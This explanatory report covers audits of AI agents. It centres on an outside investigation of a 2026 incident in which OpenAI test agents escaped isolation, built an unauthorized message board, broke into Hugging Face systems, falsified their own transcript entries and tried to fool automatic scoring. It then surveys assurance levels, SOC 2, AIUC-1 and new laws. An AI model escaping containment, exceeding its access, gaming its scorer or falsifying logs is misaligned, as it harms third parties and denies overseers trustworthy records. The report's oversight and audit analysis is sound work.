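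Evidence from trusted hardware depends on the hardware being sound. Someone who extracted a processor's signing key could produce valid reports for code that never ran. Omega and Airlock exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, which is reasonable when the user's main concern is a hacked cloud server. This exclusion matters more in an audit of a company that runs agents in its own data center, because that company has physical access to the processors that sign the evidence.

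## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep isolated from one another got past their limits and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held most of the records of what its agents had done, so outsiders could check its account only if it gave them access. It invited researchers from two nonprofits, METR, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

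### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt conducted their investigation. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. Wijk and colleagues add in METR's edition of the report that Greenblatt was under contract to METR.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between July 30 and August 16. The original plan was one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000.

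OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, whether they worked together, and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, and how training had produced the behavior.

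OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of these terms. It removed some figures, some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and most of the passages of raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 of those passages, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state that, apart from the omissions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

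The investigators worked mainly from a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission on an OpenAI server, and from about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts record each agent's tool calls, the results, and the reasoning text that the model wrote. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

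Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk calls it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but they are not confident they would have caught it.

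### Checking that the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The selection therefore missed most of the activity that the investigators had come to study.

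On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and identified the likely author of 99. If the transcripts had covered the agents who wrote only 95% of messages, a result that good would occur about 4% of the time, so the set was probably close to complete. Most transcripts still lacked small pieces, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that the set contained a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

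Any auditor can use this method when a company chooses which records to hand over, as long as two sets of records cover the same events. The method can't detect an agent that is missing from both sets. The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators didn't learn until the third visit that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

### Records that agents could write to

The evidence about the incident came from three places:

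| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's records of its own systems | which internal systems the agents reached, and when | OpenAI decided what outsiders saw |
| Hugging Face's server logs | which requests and credentials reached its servers | nothing about events inside OpenAI |
| The message board and the transcripts | how the agents worked together, and their stated reasons | agents could write or influence the entries |

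The server logs were the most independent evidence because neither OpenAI nor the investigators had produced them. Hugging Face used its own evidence to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, where the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for larger falsifications and found none, but a skillful one would be hard to detect, and their search missed some of the simple ones.

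Agents often edited log files inside their own environments, but this did not change the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. However, some agents gained control of software that carried out their tool calls, and the recording mechanism then received false information. The component that reports each event must therefore be out of an agent's reach, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and so must the stored log. A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because it detects changes made after an entry is recorded, and these entries were false when they were recorded.

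A better design would record each action twice. The harness would log the call that the model requested, and a component outside the agent's environment would log what ran or which connection opened. Suppose that in the library update, the release agent's transcript shows a test run at 14:05, but the registry's log shows a new release at the same moment. An auditor who saw the mismatch would have reason to distrust the transcript, even without knowing how the agent had altered it.

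The incident exposed other weaknesses in the records:

- Many agents shared one credential for the internal server, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed it from new work in early July.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The typical error in their tests was 12 seconds, but where such moments were rare an estimate could be hours off.
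- When the system reset an agent's environment, it could erase the latest part of the transcript.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over the machines that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the entries, but can't rule it out.

Sending each entry to separate storage as it occurs, with its time and the agent's identity, would deal with most of these problems.

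### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as the investigators' report, gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop. |
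| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
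| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |

When OpenAI asked about the intrusion on July 17, it did not know that its own agents had carried it out. It made the connection three days later, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that some of the credentials had already been revoked. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

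The earlier alerts show that OpenAI's monitoring partly worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident-response leaders did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were. An auditor reading an alert log should therefore also ask who received each alert and what they decided.

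The delay was longer in a case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly took place on June 18, and the report to the government came on September 10, 84 days later. If an affected organization deletes its server logs after 60 days and has not noticed the access itself, the logs, which are the best independent evidence, will be gone before such a late report arrives.

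Organizations sometimes don't notice that an AI model has entered their systems. When Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests, it found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organizations. The two it had managed to reach had not detected the activity. Hugging Face's logs were useful partly because the company was already investigating.

### What the transcripts added

Records at the boundaries of the two companies' systems were enough to establish that the isolation had failed. They showed that agents had left the test environment, when the agents reached Hugging Face, and which credentials the agents used. The matching credentials and server name linked the two companies' records, and nobody had to read a model's reasoning to find the match. One confirmed connection to a forbidden destination proves that a limit failed, but a log with no such connections doesn't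 prove that the limit held. If the operator had used domain allowlists, the proxy's records could have provided similar evidence.

Boundary records are much weaker evidence of how many agents took part, particularly when agents share credentials. Wijk and colleagues used the transcripts to estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many agents already believed their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's logs would probably look much the same for both goals, because either would lead agents to the same private data.

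Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized they were breaking the rules, which only the transcripts could show. The agents said they falsified records to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. These findings are less secure than the boundary evidence because they rest on text the models wrote, and another copy of one of those models did most of the selecting and summarizing.

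Neither kind of record can explain why the models behaved this way. That would require evidence about their training, which the agreement excluded.

### Access for future investigations

METR had described the access it wanted before this investigation began. It wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder lists what METR thinks they need, which goes well beyond what OpenAI provided:

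| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behavior | none |

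For an even deeper study, METR suggests removing parts of the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether the behavior changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The Indian Express said OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation, limited its scope to a single week, and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. The agreed period was longer than a week, but the criticism is largely fair because the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 7. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers into its offices. The investigators praise its staff as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave outsiders far more access than companies usually do but also decided which questions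 they could ask about its conduct.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its own incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

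A company that gives investigators generous access can still limit what they publish. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a METR study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, based on staff interviews and on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that such arrangements remain voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse access.

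## Third-party audits: assurance levels and laws

METR negotiated separate terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers have to study each agreement to know how much they can rely on METR's findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four standard levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust.

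### Four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations, and gray-box access lies somewhere between. The four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, combine these with different amounts of access to the company:

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
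| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or more of black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of gray-box access, samples of logs, incident records, safety documents and staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this deployment. |
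| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Nobody has an unknown way around the checks or can break well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining its models, even if it tried to cheat. |

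In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain and dependent on large investments. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

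METR and Redwood's investigation doesn't fit neatly into one level, because it included transcripts and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but only six days at OpenAI's offices.

The levels rank audits largely by how much of the model and the company the auditor can see, so they don't fit audits of permission limits well. An AAL-1 auditor gets an overview of a system's safeguards, while an AAL-2 auditor can examine and remove all of them. Someone checking the release agent's permissions therefore needs AAL-2's access to the harness, but could do the job without access to the weights.

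Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Two of the errors they describe are common with agents. Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines the public product but misses internal tools with broader permissions. Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but someone gives it a new tool or relaxes a rate limit, so the auditor's conclusion no longer describes the system in use.

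### SOC 2: design on one date, operation over a period

Companies that buy software services already rely on audits of this kind. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the criteria.

A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

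Suppose a company runs the library update as a service and claims that only the release agent can publish, at most once a day. For a Type 1 report dated June 30, the auditor would read the token's scope and the registry's settings, and judge whether they would enforce this claim if they worked as described. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would also examine releases and changes to the settings from those six months. The two types answer the four audit questions to different degrees:

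| Audit question | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What limit is declared? | Yes, on one date | Yes, for the period |
| Does it block when tested? | Not necessarily, since the auditor may only inspect the design | Yes, if the auditor tests refusals as well as normal use |
| Does it cover every route? | Only within the system the company describes | Only within the system the company describes |
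| Did it hold throughout the period? | No | Partly, depending on what the auditor samples |

Sampling can easily miss rare failures. In the earlier GitLab example, one runner in fifty could not start the sandbox. If an auditor checked 25 runs chosen at random, there would be a 60% chance that all 25 had the sandbox. A program that searched every job log for GitLab's warning would be much more likely to find the failure, provided the logs were complete.

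Neither type of report shows whether the limit covers every route, because the auditor examines the system as the company describes it. If the company leaves out an old API key that can also publish the library, the auditor could still issue a favorable report on everything else.

AIUC-1, a certification that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, deals with agents more directly. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to assess companies against it, says auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts. The code and configuration are the right evidence for a permission limit, because the prompts mainly test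 the model.

The AICPA has started to combine the two approaches through a joint offering with AIUC for AI systems and agents, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, October 2026). The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, and comments on the proposed update are due by January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

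### Does an auditor need to see inside the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. An auditor who has the weights can compute which inputs are most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study how the model reaches its answers, or retrain it slightly to see whether safety training has hidden a dangerous ability.

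Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company developed and deployed the system, including code, documentation and internal test results.

The opposing argument is that permission and resource limits are outside the model, so an auditor can check them with configurations, tests and logs. If the registry rejects every release without a valid token, an agent without a token can't publish, whatever the model's weights are. Better access to the model might help the auditor predict how hard the agent will try to publish, but the registry would still reject the release.

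This argument is correct for claims about what the limits allow, but it doesn't justify query-only audits. Someone who can only chat with the release agent can't see its token's scope, read the registry's settings or find a second route. Checking a limit requires evidence much closer to Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box access than to black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access but also treats it as a minimum. It supports query access because queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit, and it doesn't settle when auditors need more.

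The two sides therefore have no reason to disagree about claims such as "this token cannot publish beta" or "the registry accepted no release of beta last year". Nor should they disagree that a perfect set of permission rules says nothing about whether a model has hidden goals. The real disagreement concerns claims that depend on both the model and the limit:

- **The limit will hold against this model.** A more capable model might find a flaw in the sandbox that the denial tests missed. To estimate that risk, the auditor has to know how good the model is at finding such flaws, and a model might perform worse in a test than it can.
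- **A second model will catch dangerous calls.** Claude Code's classifier and Progent's policy writer are themselves language models. The logs show what they decided, but not how they would respond to an attack nobody has tried.
- **Permitted actions will be harmless.** The release agent has permission to publish alpha, so the safety of a release depends on what the agents put in it.

For these claims, Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument. A developer can reduce the need for model access by making narrower claims and enforcing them with simple software, but some need remains as long as the agents are permitted to do something harmful. Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, note both that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep its risk low and that safe components can still form an unsafe system when a developer chains their tool calls.

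### What current rules require

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its text. The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

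The accord doesn't mention agents' permissions, but it comes close to mentioning containment when it requires the companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ..." An auditor can't test for "unintended" access until the company has declared which systems its models may reach. The outside auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended." This resembles the assessment in a Type 2 report, although the accord doesn't set a period for the auditor to cover.

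The quoted text also doesn't specify what access an auditor should get. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord sets no common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound, because two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

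Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The minimum standards could give auditors the declared limits that the accord lacks.

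**Illinois SB 315**, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state law to do so. The threshold is more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

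Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the topics the framework must address, including cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The summary doesn't mention agents' permissions, but the item on internal use is relevant because the agents in the July incident were running in OpenAI's internal tests. The Act also sets requirements for auditors' access and for publishing audit results.

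The effect on agents will depend heavily on what developers write in their frameworks. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a commitment to block test agents from the internet, but has little to check if the framework mentions only "appropriate safeguards". The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Act as a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work, but vague commitments would weaken that shift.

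A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a procedure for recognizing federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, since it is voluntary.

**California's AB 1405 and SB 813.** Both bills were introduced in 2025. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state designate private organizations to certify developers. Neither bill would set permissions for agents. Enrollment would make auditors easier to hold accountable, but it wouldn't by itself give them access to a developer's systems.

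The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools employers use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which is longer than the 84-day delay in the Medicare case. But an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the logging rules don't require limits on an agent's permissions.

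Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing. Under Article 92, the European Commission can carry out its own evaluation, appoint independent experts, and request access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code. This access could go much deeper than what a company might offer voluntarily, but the Commission can decide whether to use this power and is not required to conduct regular audits. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the required assessment itself.

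### When an audit becomes a checklist

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to ask for little and finish quickly. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA says on its page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

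AIUC-1 has some of the same problems. It doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor can choose which agent to certify and which tools to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused harm. This incentive applies only to losses that AIUC insures.

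Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as one remedy, with audit conclusions that expire when the system changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once a year, examine each major release when it comes out, and use software to monitor settings that can change within a day. If a file of permission rules has a 1% chance of changing on any given day, it has an even chance of changing within 69 days, so an annual audit could be out of date for most of the year.

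It is hard to decide which changes to a model matter, because its behavior can shift gradually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no agreed threshold for repeating an assessment. Permission rules allow a more exact test, because a solver like Progent's can check whether a change narrows or expands the permissions. The certificate would stay valid if the change only narrowed them, but an expansion would suspend it until someone checked the new rules. Changes to the tools themselves would also have to trigger a review.

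Monitoring doesn't help with agents that the company left out of the audit. To cover those agents, auditors need the freedom to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would examine audit quality and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Audits of permission limits would be relatively easy to supervise, because the body could resend the same prewritten calls and compare the refusals. Judging whether the original auditor had looked for every route would be harder.

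Even with oversight, who pays the auditor remains a problem. Brundage and colleagues want audit fees to be independent of the findings, but an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want audit firms not to rely heavily on one client. In other industries the threshold is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to stay under with so few frontier developers to audit. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in those developers, so strict independence rules could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.
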